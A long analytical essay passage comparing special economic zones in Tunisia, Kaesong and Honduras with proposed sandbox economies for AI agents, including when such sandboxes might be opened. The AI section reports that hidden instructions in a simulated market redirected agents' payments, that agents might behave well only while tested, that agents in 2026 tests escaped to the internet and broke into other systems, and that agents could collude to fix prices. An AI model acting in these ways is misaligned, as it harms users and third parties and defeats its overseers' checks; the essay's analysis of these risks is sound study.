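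The divide also hurt onshore firms. The head of a large clothing group with factories on both sides asked why a small manufacturer should import five rolls of cloth when an offshore company nearby had a thousand rolls of the same fabric in stock. Exporters bought little from local suppliers, and only about 33 of every 100 dinars of Tunisian exports in 2009 came from work done in the country.

### Why Tunisia merged its taxes

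The incentives cost 2.2% of GDP in 2009, and about two-thirds of that went to exporters. In a 2012 survey, 51% of investors said they would not have invested without incentives. The Bank accepted this answer only from firms that also named tax among their three main reasons for investing, which reduced the share to 21%. It therefore concluded that 79% of the cost was wasted.

That conclusion goes too far. A firm can rank tax fourth and still need the tax break to make a project profitable. The calculation also treats a share of firms as a share of the money, although about a tenth of the companies receiving tax relief got over 90% of it. The 79% estimate of waste is too high if the large recipients were more sensitive to tax than the small ones, and too low if they were less sensitive.

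The World Bank wanted Tunisia to end the split between the two regimes. In its press release for the study, the Bank claimed that removing the obstacles to growth would double job creation to 100,000 a year (World Bank, 2014). In January 2014, Tunisia had begun to narrow the tax gap by taxing export profits at 10% and cutting the ordinary company rate from 30% to 25%.

Pressure from the European Union was decisive. In December 2017 the EU put Tunisia on its first blacklist of uncooperative tax jurisdictions because it regarded tax relief reserved for exporters as harmful competition. It moved Tunisia to a watch list the following month, after the government promised to change the rules. A law passed in December 2018 abolished the exporters' separate tax treatment, and from 2021 exporters and most other companies paid tax at 15%.

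Mauritius had settled on the same rate. As in Ireland, European officials objected to the export condition but did not choose the new rate. Tunisia picked a low one, presumably to keep its factories. The merger covered only tax. Exporters still imported materials duty-free, so customs officers still had to police a second line.

### Kaesong

The Kaesong Industrial Complex stood just north of the border between the two Koreas. South Korean companies supplied the machinery, materials and electricity, North Korea supplied the workers, and most of the goods went to South Korea. The first factories opened in late 2004. By the time the complex closed, more than 120 companies employed about 54,000 North Koreans on 3.3 of the 66 square kilometres originally planned.

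At Kaesong, North Korea's government worried more about information than about untaxed goods. Its officials chose the workers, who came by bus from the surrounding area, and ordinary North Koreans could not enter to look for work. Southern managers gave instructions through North Korean supervisors and could not bring in southern newspapers or use their own mobile phones.

The companies also had to pay wages in dollars to a North Korean state agency, which took a share and gave the workers local currency and vouchers. The minimum wage started at $50 a month and reached about $74 by 2015, though overtime and allowances raised the average cost per worker well above that. How much the workers received is uncertain.

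Managers at Kaesong couldn't hand out cash bonuses, so they gave workers snacks, especially Choco Pies, a South Korean marshmallow cake. Workers took the cakes home, and many ended up for sale in North Korean markets at high prices. A price gap caused this leakage, which also spread information, since anyone who ate one could tell that southern factories made good, cheap food. In 2014 the North's authorities pressed the companies to stop giving them out.

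### Two governments, two closures

North Korea was the first to close the park. It withdrew its workers in April 2013, during a crisis that followed a nuclear test, and the factories stood idle for five months. On 14 August the two governments promised to keep the park running whatever the political situation, according to KBS World's *Complexe de Gaeseong*. But in February 2016, after another North Korean nuclear test and a rocket launch, South Korea suspended operations. The next day the North expelled the remaining southerners and froze the companies' assets.

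South Korea justified the closure by saying that most of the wage money went to the North's ruling party and its weapons programmes. The minister responsible soon admitted that he had no firm proof, and in 2017 an official review found that the claim rested mainly on defectors' testimony. The worry was still reasonable, because the North Korean state collected all the wages in dollars, which it could easily divert.

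South Korea's present government wants to reopen the park. *Seoul laments ‘self-inflicted’ closure of joint industrial park with North Korea* (Kim, 2026) reports that the unification ministry blamed both conservative and progressive governments for failing to restart it. According to KBS World, the ministry also regrets that Seoul did not respond when Kim Jong-un offered in January 2019 to reopen the park without conditions. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Unification Ministry hopes for prompt reopening of shuttered inter-Korean factory complex* (2026) says the first step is to restore communication between the two governments, which suggests that reopening is far off.

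Relations have worsened since Kim's offer. North Korea blew up the two governments' liaison office at Kaesong in 2020, and in September 2026 a Seoul court ordered it to pay 44.6 billion won for the building (Kim, 2026, *North Korea ordered to pay $32 million for destroying inter-Korean office*). United Nations sanctions adopted after the closure also ban North Korean textile exports and joint ventures with the North. South Korea's parliament has more than tripled the 2027 budget for infrastructure loans to inter-Korean projects (Kim, 2026, *Seoul triples budget for inter-Korean projects, slashes funds for human rights*), but the park cannot reopen without the North.

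The ministry calls Kaesong a testing ground for reunification, but for North Korea it was a source of dollars, about $120 million in 2015 by Seoul's estimate. Extending Kaesong's arrangements to the rest of the country would have exposed many more people to southern managers and goods. Because the park paid North Korea well by keeping contact limited, even excellent results would have given the country's leaders little reason to open the boundary.

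### Honduras and its self-governing zones

In 2013 Honduras authorised Zones for Employment and Economic Development, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs, which could write most of their own rules, collect their own taxes and set up their own courts for civil disputes. National criminal law still applied, and an appointed committee supervised the zones. Supporters hoped that good institutions in a small area would attract investment that weak national institutions had kept away.

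Honduras's Supreme Court struck down an earlier version of the zone law in 2012. Two months later, Congress dismissed four of the judges who had ruled against it, officially over a different case, and then amended the constitution to allow the zones.

The best-known zone is Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán. Its chief executive, Erick Brimen, claims it had about 600 companies and 3,500 jobs at its peak, according to El Heraldo's *Zede en Honduras*. That is about six jobs per company, so many firms may have used the zone mainly as a place to register. Brimen also says Honduras could raise employment from 500,000 to five million in 10 to 20 years, but nothing that has happened in Próspera comes close to supporting that.

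Many Hondurans saw the zones as a surrender of sovereignty. On Roatán, villagers next to Próspera feared losing their homes because the law allowed the state to expropriate land for zones. Próspera promised never to use that power, and Juan Carlos Barrientos, a constitutional lawyer, told El Heraldo that there were no expropriations. But the villagers had to consider that the law would outlast the promises of the company's current managers.

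Xiomara Castro campaigned against the zones and became president in January 2022. That April, all parties in Congress, including the one that had created the law, voted to repeal it unanimously. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional with retroactive effect, as though the law had never existed. The ruling did not order the zones to close, according to La Prensa's *Honduras suma nueva demanda internacional tras salida del Ciadi*.

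### Fifty years of guarantees

Próspera's investors argue that the state promised them stability. Brimen says the ZEDE law required a transition of at least ten years and that treaties protected existing investments for fifty. The company took Honduras to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. Próspera first claimed more than $10.7 billion and later reduced this to about $1.63 billion, roughly $466,000 for each job it says it had at its peak. The operator of a second zone, Ciudad Morazán, is claiming another $100 million.

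In an early ruling, the arbitrators rejected Honduras's argument that Próspera should go to the local courts first. They called that pointless because the Supreme Court had already upheld the repeal, according to Proceso Digital's *Honduras pierde primera batalla ante CIADI por demanda de Honduras Prospera Inc*. The decision let the case continue without settling who was right. Barrientos thinks the Honduran court was entitled to rule retroactively but that the investors have grounds for a claim, since they invested while the law was in force. They will still have to prove how much they lost.

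Castro took Honduras out of ICSID in August 2024, which did not stop the existing cases. Her successor, Nasry Asfura, whose party created the zones, brought the country back in August 2026. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* quotes an arbitration specialist who expects a decision on Próspera in 2028. An official at the attorney general's office says in La Prensa's *PGR* that the state does not intend to settle for now. As 2026 ends, the firms are operating without the law that attracted them, and nobody knows how much closing the zones will cost.

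Long guarantees make it hard to use a zone as an experiment. Beijing could cut back its support for ten coastal cities in 1985 because it had not given them fifty-year guarantees. Honduras may have to pay $1.63 billion for changing its mind, which makes its zones a commitment rather than an experiment. Investors can fairly answer that nobody would build in a country where the next Congress can repeal everything, and events in Honduras proved them right. But a guarantee that survives an election also prevents voters from acting on what they learned from the trial.

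### How a trial can change a vote

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) explains how voters can reject a reform that would leave most of them better off, even when everyone knows its overall effects. Rodrik also described the bargain in Mauritius.

Suppose that under a reform, 51 of 100 voters would gain 5 each and the other 49 would lose 1 each, for a net gain of 206. If everyone knew which group they were in, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49. But suppose only 49 of the winners can tell that they will win.

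| Voters | What they know | Expected result for each | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | They will gain | +5 | For |
| 51 | Two of them will gain and 49 will lose | −0.76 | Against |

The figure for the second group is (2 × 5 − 49 × 1) ÷ 51. Each of these voters has a small chance of winning and a large chance of losing, so all 51 vote no, including the two who would have gained. The reform fails, although a majority would have supported it once it was in place.

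A trial can help by showing the last two winners that they will gain, so that they switch sides and the reform passes. It can also help by identifying only losers. If 40 of the 49 losers learn that they will lose, 11 people remain in doubt, and each now expects to gain (2 × 5 − 9 × 1) ÷ 11, or about 0.09. All 11 vote yes, and the reform passes by 60 to 40.

Information can also lead voters to reject a good reform. If 40 voters would gain 5 each and 60 would lose 1 each, but nobody knows which group they are in, everyone expects to gain 1.4 on average and votes yes. If a trial reveals the losers before the vote, the reform loses 60 to 40, although it would still have produced a total gain of 140. A government that wants to open a zone should therefore not assume that more evidence will help it.

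A zone also shows only imperfectly who would gain from free trade. It may show that shoe factories do well, but the owner of a shoe factory in another town still doesn't know whether his will survive. And the argument assumes that a majority decides, which was not the case in Ben Ali's Tunisia or in North Korea.

### Sparing the losers

Another way to get a reform past its opponents is to make sure nobody loses from it. *Reform without Losers*, by Lau, Qian and Roland, uses this idea to explain how China freed prices while it still had a planned economy. The state kept enforcing the old plan and let people trade freely beyond it.

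For example, a steel mill might have to deliver 100 tonnes to a tractor factory at 100 yuan a tonne when the market price is 150. Freeing all prices at once would cost the tractor factory an extra 5,000 yuan. If the mill must still deliver its 100 tonnes at the old price but can sell any extra at 150, the tractor factory loses nothing and the mill gains from producing more. The plan works as a hidden payment to those reform would have hurt, so the state has to keep enforcing it.

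Lau and colleagues were writing about prices, but a walled zone can spare the firms outside it in much the same way, as Mauritius's did. The mill's obligation mattered less as production grew because it was for a fixed quantity, whereas a tariff protects everything its beneficiaries sell, including whatever they add later. Tunisia's protected sector therefore did not fade away as its exporters grew.

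### When the zone's own members prefer the wall

A successful zone also creates a group with something to lose. Moberg (2014) warns in *The political economy of special economic zones* that zones in the wrong institutional setting cause rent-seeking, where people work to win privileges instead of producing more. A firm that has won a privilege may want to keep it exclusive.

How hard a zone firm resists opening should depend on the kind of opening. Suppose the firm pays 10% tax on a profit of 100 and ordinary firms pay 30%. If the government gives everyone the 10% rate, the zone firm still keeps 90, at least until its rivals grow and compete for its workers. If the government sets a single rate of 20%, the firm keeps only 80, and it can calculate that loss in advance. Zone firms therefore have more reason to fight a compromise rate, such as the one China adopted in 2008, than the extension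 of their own terms to everyone.

Moberg and Tarko (2021) are more hopeful in *Special economic zones and liberalization avalanches*. They argue that successful zones benefit other regions and that credible reforms can turn a zone's opponents into supporters. Ciccone (2004) finds a similar effect among voters in *Resistance to Reform*, a comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's paper of the same title. Reform encourages people to move into activities that gain from it, and they then vote to keep it. In a walled zone, however, they would be voting to keep the zone. A worker who has moved to Shenzhen for a better job wants the zone to survive, but she may not want every other city to have the same rules.

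### What the three cases say about these arguments

Tunisia best fits the idea of reform without losers, since its export regime left protected firms alone and lasted for decades. The voting argument explains Tunisia less well, because after forty years people must have known fairly clearly who would win and lose from opening the onshore economy. Before 2011 the likely losers included the president's family, who with better information would have known what to defend.

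The evidence on Tunisia's exporters only partly supports the idea that insiders resist opening. Benamor and the head of the clothing group both wanted easier trade across the boundary, which was costing one of them a fifth of his sales and separated the other's factories. The Bank picked these two businessmen to illustrate its argument, so they can't be taken to represent thousands of firms, and neither was asking for a higher tax rate. Still, exporters who want customers at home may support opening the boundary to goods while opposing a merger of taxes.

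The most powerful insider at Kaesong was the North Korean state, which collected the wages and controlled contact between the two sides. It had the clearest interest in keeping the zone an exception. South Korean companies might have preferred to hire freely across the North, but they had no say.

Honduras comes closest to the voting example. In a country of about ten million people, 3,500 jobs were too few for many voters to see that they personally would gain, while the law's power to take land gave people near a zone reason to fear that they would lose. The zones had removed little tariff protection, so on paper the reform should have had few losers. But many opponents cared about who makes the law, and paying protected firms would not have addressed that concern.

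### The successful zones that nobody studies

Famous zones are a poor guide to how often success leads to opening, because being opened is part of what makes a zone famous. Suppose 40 zones do well. Governments open ten of them by extending the zones' rules more widely, and all ten become famous. The other 30 remain profitable enclaves, and only two of those become famous. Someone who studies the 12 famous zones will find that governments opened 83% of them, when the true figure for all 40 successful zones is 25%.

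This problem comes on top of China's habit of choosing favourable trial sites. It affects Shenzhen most, since few people would write about its fence if the rules inside had never spread. The question in the title of Farole and Moberg's *It worked in China, so why not in Africa?* (2014) is a useful corrective because it concerns places where the Chinese model did not work. Kaesong and Próspera are unusual in a different way, because their political conflicts made them better known than most zones of their size.

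There is no agreed count of zones that failed or stayed enclaves, partly because people disagree about what failure means. A zone with full factories and no local suppliers meets the aim of creating jobs but not the aim of changing the national economy. Moberg and Tarko state that most zones fail because of rent-seeking, but they used a formal model and case studies, which can show how zones fail but not that most do. UNCTAD's worldwide count doesn't show how many zones had met their aims.

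## Would a successful AI agent sandbox be opened on purpose?

The owner of a successful AI agent sandbox would probably open it on purpose, a little at a time, because they would earn almost nothing from a sealed one. But nobody would have decided how exposed the human economy should be to AI agents, since that exposure depends on what many companies, users and governments do at once. There is much less evidence about sandboxes than about zones, and it comes mainly from simulations, one company's office market, and a European testing scheme that member states have until August 2027 to set up.

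### One boundary instead of two

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposed the sandbox economy as a way to analyse trade between AI agents. An AI agent here is a program, usually built on a language model, that searches, negotiates or pays on someone's behalf. Suppose two people want the same holiday apartment on the same date. Their agents negotiate, and the agent that gets the apartment pays the other in a virtual currency, which the other can spend on a later request.

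The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, sort these economies by origin and by permeability. Someone may design a sandbox economy, or one may emerge as people adopt agents. Permeability is how much events inside the economy and events outside it can affect each other.

| | Mostly impermeable | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A simulated market for safety tests | A pilot that manages a real service, such as a campus energy grid |
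| Emergent | Agents trade mainly with each other because dealing with people is impractical | Agents simply join the ordinary economy |

Unless something changes, Tomašev and colleagues expect an agent economy to emerge unplanned, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They also think a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless. It couldn't handle the holiday example, in which the agents have to contact a real landlord and someone has to pay the rent.

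Shenzhen could trade with the world across its outer border, the "first line", while its inner border, the "second line", protected the rest of China. A sandbox economy borders only the human economy, so anything valuable it produces has to cross the same boundary as the risks.

A sandbox's operator could control that crossing by giving agents their own currency and regulating its exchange for ordinary money. This resembles Shanghai's free trade accounts, and people could get around it in a similar way. Suppose one agent sends another 1,000 credits as a gift, and the second agent's owner sends the first agent's owner $10 through an ordinary bank. The owners have exchanged currencies outside the official channel, but the sandbox's records show only a gift.

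Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property that is "not under the control of any single actor". Suppose, for example, that ten companies each run an agent market. Opening one earns its owner 5 but imposes a risk worth 1 on each of the ten companies, including the owner. Each company is therefore 4 better off if it opens, whatever the others do. But if all ten deliberately open their markets, each earns 5 and bears 10, so they all end up worse off than if none had opened, which no company chose.

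### Who would hold the gate

*Virtual Agent Economies* contains no plan for opening a closed sandbox, though three passages come close. Tomašev and colleagues expect that higher-risk sectors may require agents to pass tests in a sealed sandbox first. They recommend pilots under a regulator's supervision, for example to manage a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water. They also want major changes to be rolled out gradually, and only with "the support and buy-in from all stakeholders".

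They don't specify which authority would decide whether to open the sandbox, or what results would justify opening it or closing it again. Requiring everyone's support would also give a veto to anyone who expected to lose from opening, and Tunisia's protected firms would presumably have used one.

A follow-up paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), describes the wall in more detail. It proposes keeping agent markets separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways, and a person would check payments, code and messages before they affected the real world.

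Those checks would limit how far the market could grow. If a check takes one minute, 10 million trades a day would need nearly 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The earlier paper describes a more practical arrangement in which software monitors every trade, other software freezes suspicious ones, and people review only the hardest cases. If one trade in 1,000 reached a person, 21 reviewers would be enough. But the market's safety would then depend mostly on the software that chose which trades people reviewed.

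### What the trials have found

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, with up to 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a particular dish and has outdoor seating and live music. It searches, questions the businesses' agents, compares their offers and pays. A purchase has value to the customer only if it meets every requirement, and the score is that value minus the price.

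When the researchers gave agents the three best matches, two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came very close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with a longer list of results. Showing 100 results instead of three cut customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

All the models tended to take the first offer they received, choosing it 60–100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In a market like that, a restaurant gains more from answering quickly than from cooking better food or charging less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every attempt to manipulate it, but some models were easy to manipulate, and hidden instructions in a business's description often redirected all their payments to that business.

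These are 2025 models, and later ones may have fewer of these faults. The more lasting lesson for testing is Bansal and colleagues' warning that parts which work well alone can combine into problems "apparent only at scale". One likely source of such problems is agents learning from earlier trades, which their own market did not include.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial with real goods. The company gave 69 employees $100 each and had its Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person beforehand, then the agents posted items, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

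Anthropic ran the same market four times, and people exchanged goods from only one run. In two of the runs, it randomly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model received $2.68 more on average and buyers with it paid $2.45 less, each about a fifth of the $12 median price. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

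Satisfied users are therefore weak evidence that an agent market treats them well, and an owner who wanted to know would have to measure their treatment directly. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, does this by comparing agents' claims with records of who owns an item, what condition it is in and whether the seller has already promised it to someone else. It reports safety failures alongside earnings. An agent that hid a bike's broken latch might score well on earnings alone.

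The European Union's AI regulatory sandboxes are a different kind of trial, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The EU's AI Act originally required every member state to have one by August 2026. Amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and a European Parliament summary gives the new deadline as 2 August 2027. The EU's AI Office may also set up a sandbox for the whole Union, with priority for smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

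| Trial | What is at stake | Who could widen it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's simulated market | Invented orders and money | Microsoft, or anyone who adapts its published code | The researchers report no version with real customers |
| Anthropic's office market | Employees' belongings | Anthropic | The company's report announces no wider market |
| EU regulatory sandboxes | Companies' products | National authorities and the AI Office | States have until August 2027 |

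The regulatory sandboxes come closest to having a named gatekeeper. Under the AI Act, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use to help show that its product complies with the law. But opening a zone extends its rules to other places, whereas a product that leaves a regulatory sandbox has to follow the ordinary rules. The procedure also deals with individual products, while many of the risks of an agent market come from different companies' agents interacting.

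Anthropic's trial shows that success alone is not enough to get a market opened. The company was pleased with the results but said the set-up did not reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed in the real world. It ran the trial to learn about agents and had not promised to offer the service to anyone else.

### Reasons to open

Owners have a commercial reason to open a sandbox, since they can't profit from the work done inside until some of it leaves. Suppose checking a contract costs $5 of agents' time inside and $200 from a lawyer outside. Customers would want the cheaper version. If the owner refused to sell it, an employee with access could copy the finished work out and charge $100 for it. This is another case of the price gap, and the owner might prefer selling the service to policing the employee.

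A controlled gate would release most of that value, though. The owner could sell checked contracts while the agents kept trading among themselves inside the sandbox. The commercial argument therefore supports letting particular services out much more than it supports letting the agents hire, borrow and spend freely outside.

Agent trials can also produce better evidence than zones did, because they can be repeated. Beijing could not rerun Shenzhen without Hong Kong next door, but Anthropic could run its market with different models, and Microsoft repeated each experiment five times. A sandbox's owner could make agents wait a minute before accepting an offer, run the market again, and see whether slower businesses got more customers.

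But repetition doesn't make a market realistic. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed simulated economies and found few that had validated economic mechanisms or were continually checked against real data. Anthropic's market had real people and goods, but like China's trial sites it was a favourable place to start, because the people were volunteers from Anthropic's own staff and the company did not make the trading especially competitive.

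Users may also press for access. In Anthropic's survey, 46% said they would pay for a similar service. That might encourage a company to sell one, but the respondents were Anthropic's own employees and had just been given $100. Tomašev and colleagues think job losses are perhaps the most significant challenge of a permeable sandbox. A survey of users could miss the people who would lose from opening, such as a bookkeeper whose clients switch to agents, because they may never use the market.

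Competition may matter more than any of this. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists existing technical standards that let agents reach a resource, pay for it, and show who they are and how they have behaved. No standard yet exists for deciding which agent gets a resource that many want. A company could therefore open a market today without this important part, and a more careful rival might lose customers by waiting. Competition for foreign factories helped push Ireland and Mauritius towards low tax rates for everyone. Under similar pressure, an owner may deliberately open a sandbox whatever the trial found.

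### What 10,000 good trades can prove

Suppose an owner has run 10,000 trades without a serious failure, such as an agent emptying its user's bank account. Assume for now that the trades are independent and that each has the same chance of failing, *p*. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0003.

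The record is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that upper limit, an open market handling 10 million trades a day would have about 3,000 serious failures daily. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the trial is too small to show it. The owner would need about 30 million trades without a failure to lower the limit to one failure a day.

Anthropic's market, with 186 deals, was much smaller than the one in this example. Even if none of those deals counted as a serious failure, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 1.6%. Anthropic would have to run about 54 markets of that size to reach 10,000 deals.

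By the same arithmetic, the owner could open the sandbox in stages, using the record from each stage to justify a higher limit in the next. Suppose people will accept a risk of up to three serious failures a day. After the first 10,000 trades, the owner could allow 10,000 a day. If nothing went wrong for 100 days, the record would cover about a million trades, and the limit could rise to a million a day. After nine more such days, it could rise to 10 million, which would bring the sandbox to full volume in less than four months.

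That schedule is too optimistic because trades between agents aren't independent. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six initially identical agents. The agents needed energy to keep going and earned it by solving computer security tasks. They could also talk, vote and transfer energy to one another. Although nobody told them to lend or bargain, they made loans, promised each other access to tasks and exchanged votes for access.

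In 12 of those worlds the agents made 86 transfers, 34 of which went to agents without enough energy for the next daily charge. Of those 34 transfers, 32 were large enough to cover it. Some agents therefore came to depend on others to stay in the market. When agents lend to and rescue each other like this, one agent's failure can make its lenders fail too, so counting trades separately will understate the danger.

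Suppose linked trades fail together in groups of 100. The 10,000 trades are then only 100 independent observations, and the upper bound rises to about 3% of groups. At 10 million trades a day there are 100,000 groups, so up to 3,000 groups, or 300,000 trades, could fail each day. That is 100 times as many as the same record would allow if trades failed independently.

Even this assumes that the trial contained every kind of failure the larger market could produce. A market of 100 agents has 4,950 possible pairs, and one of 10,000 has about 50 million. *Distributional AGI Safety* gives collusion as an example of a collective harm that tests of individual agents may not predict. A group may also have abilities that none of its members has. One agent might gather company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a financial report.

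Limiting what each agent can lose would help, but it doesn't solve this problem. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes audits that sort agents into tiers by robustness, with a cap on each tier's financial exposure. This is a sensible way to open a market to one agent at a time. The paper also claims to prove that the economy's overall safety, defined as the agents' average robustness weighted by exposure, never falls as the economy grows.

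That claim looks doubtful. If existing agents have a total exposure of 100 and a robustness of 0.9, adding one with an exposure of 10 and a robustness of 0.6 lowers the average, weighted by exposure, to about 0.87. The average recovers only if other agents improve. The measure also scores each agent separately, so it would not detect two robust agents that had learned to fix prices together.

### Reasons it might stay shut, or open by accident

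No single authority controls the agent economy, which is a serious obstacle to any planned opening of the whole economy. A company can keep its own market closed while its rivals connect theirs to banks and shops. The economy would then become permeable without anyone having approved it. This would be leakage on a very large scale, though most of it would break no rule.

Control may be more concentrated than this suggests. An agent that spends ordinary money usually needs a payment company, and Bansal and colleagues mention that Google developed its payment standard for agents with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. If the large payment companies refused agents that had not passed an audit, they would act much like a customs post. Agents might avoid this check by using cryptocurrency, much as boats avoided Hainan's official ports. Tomašev and colleagues raise the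 possibility that governments could also make trade with unregistered agents illegal.

Owners may also prefer to keep their markets exclusive, as firms in a successful zone sometimes do. Suppose an owner earns $2 million from a 2% fee on $100 million of trade, and letting in other companies' agents would force the fee down to 0.5%. Opening would then raise the owner's income only if trade more than quadrupled. Tomašev and colleagues want open technical standards partly to prevent such "walled gardens".

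But owners usually want more customers, so an owner like this one might welcome millions of users while shutting out rival agents. The market would look open to the public, although the restriction that earned the owner its fee would still be in place. Regulators could require the owner to admit rivals, but they would then have to decide which agents were safe enough.

A harder objection is that agents may behave differently once the test is over. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare training an agent to writing a contract. No contract can cover every situation, and designers can't specify every goal when they train agents, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". An agent that could tell a test from real trade might follow the rules only during the test. Real money would also attract swindlers who had no reason to attack a simulation.

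Owners can reduce this problem by making tests resemble ordinary trade, auditing without warning and continuing to test after they open the sandbox. They can also pay outsiders to attack the market while it is still small. These measures make a good record harder to fake, but they don't prove that an agent will behave well later. Permission to trade outside should therefore expire unless someone renews it, like India's duty relief for its zones.

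Walls around AI agents have already failed. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the real internet and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies paused some of their training or testing. OpenAI had resumed by the end of August but paused again in September after an agent got past its network controls. These pauses are examples of re-sealing after a leak, as in Hainan in 1985. Because they involved test environments and not agent markets, they don't show what a company would do with a profitable market that had stayed behind its wall.

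### Where the comparison with zones fails

Zones changed slowly enough for governments to correct mistakes. China's foreign exchange reserves fell for nine months before Beijing cut back its support for ten of the fourteen coastal cities in July 1985. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. Tomašev and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. A committee that meets monthly could not have re-sealed that market in time, so an agent market needs automatic limits before it opens. Speed also has an advantage, because a large market can collect evidence from millions of trades in a day. But harms such as lost jobs or a gradual loss of bargaining power would still take years to show up.

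An agent's software can also be copied, unlike a car smuggled out of a zone. The smuggler needs another car each time, but someone who gets the software out of a sandbox once can run thousands of copies. Stopping 99% of attempts to copy a program may therefore achieve very little, even though stopping 99% of smuggled cars would nearly end the trade. Copies also tend to share the same faults. Two factories in Shenzhen had different managers, whereas a million agents built on one model might all make the same mistake, such as accepting the first offer they receive.

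An agent market's rules may be as safe to copy as Shanghai's company registration rule. But agents can work anywhere with an internet connection, so opening a sandbox in one country may also open it in countries that never agreed to it.

It is hard to say whether opening an agent market would be easier to reverse than opening a zone. The market's owner can switch off its servers in minutes, while Shenzhen's fence took years to build and years to remove. But switching off the servers doesn't recover stolen money or copies of the agents that other people are running. Firms that have dismissed the staff who used to do the work can't quickly go back either. A market is easiest to close early on, when few people depend on it, but that is also when the owner knows least about how it will behave.

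Finally, the government that decided whether to open a zone controlled both sides of the boundary between the zone and the rest of the country. China's State Council could enlarge Shenzhen's zone, change the national tax rate and abolish the fence. The owner of an agent market controls the market and perhaps access to it, but the people exposed to it live under many governments. Zone governments were often unaccountable too, and Shenzhen's residents did not vote on the fence. But Beijing had to deal with the effects on the rest of China, whereas if a company opens an agent market, much of the harm may fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.
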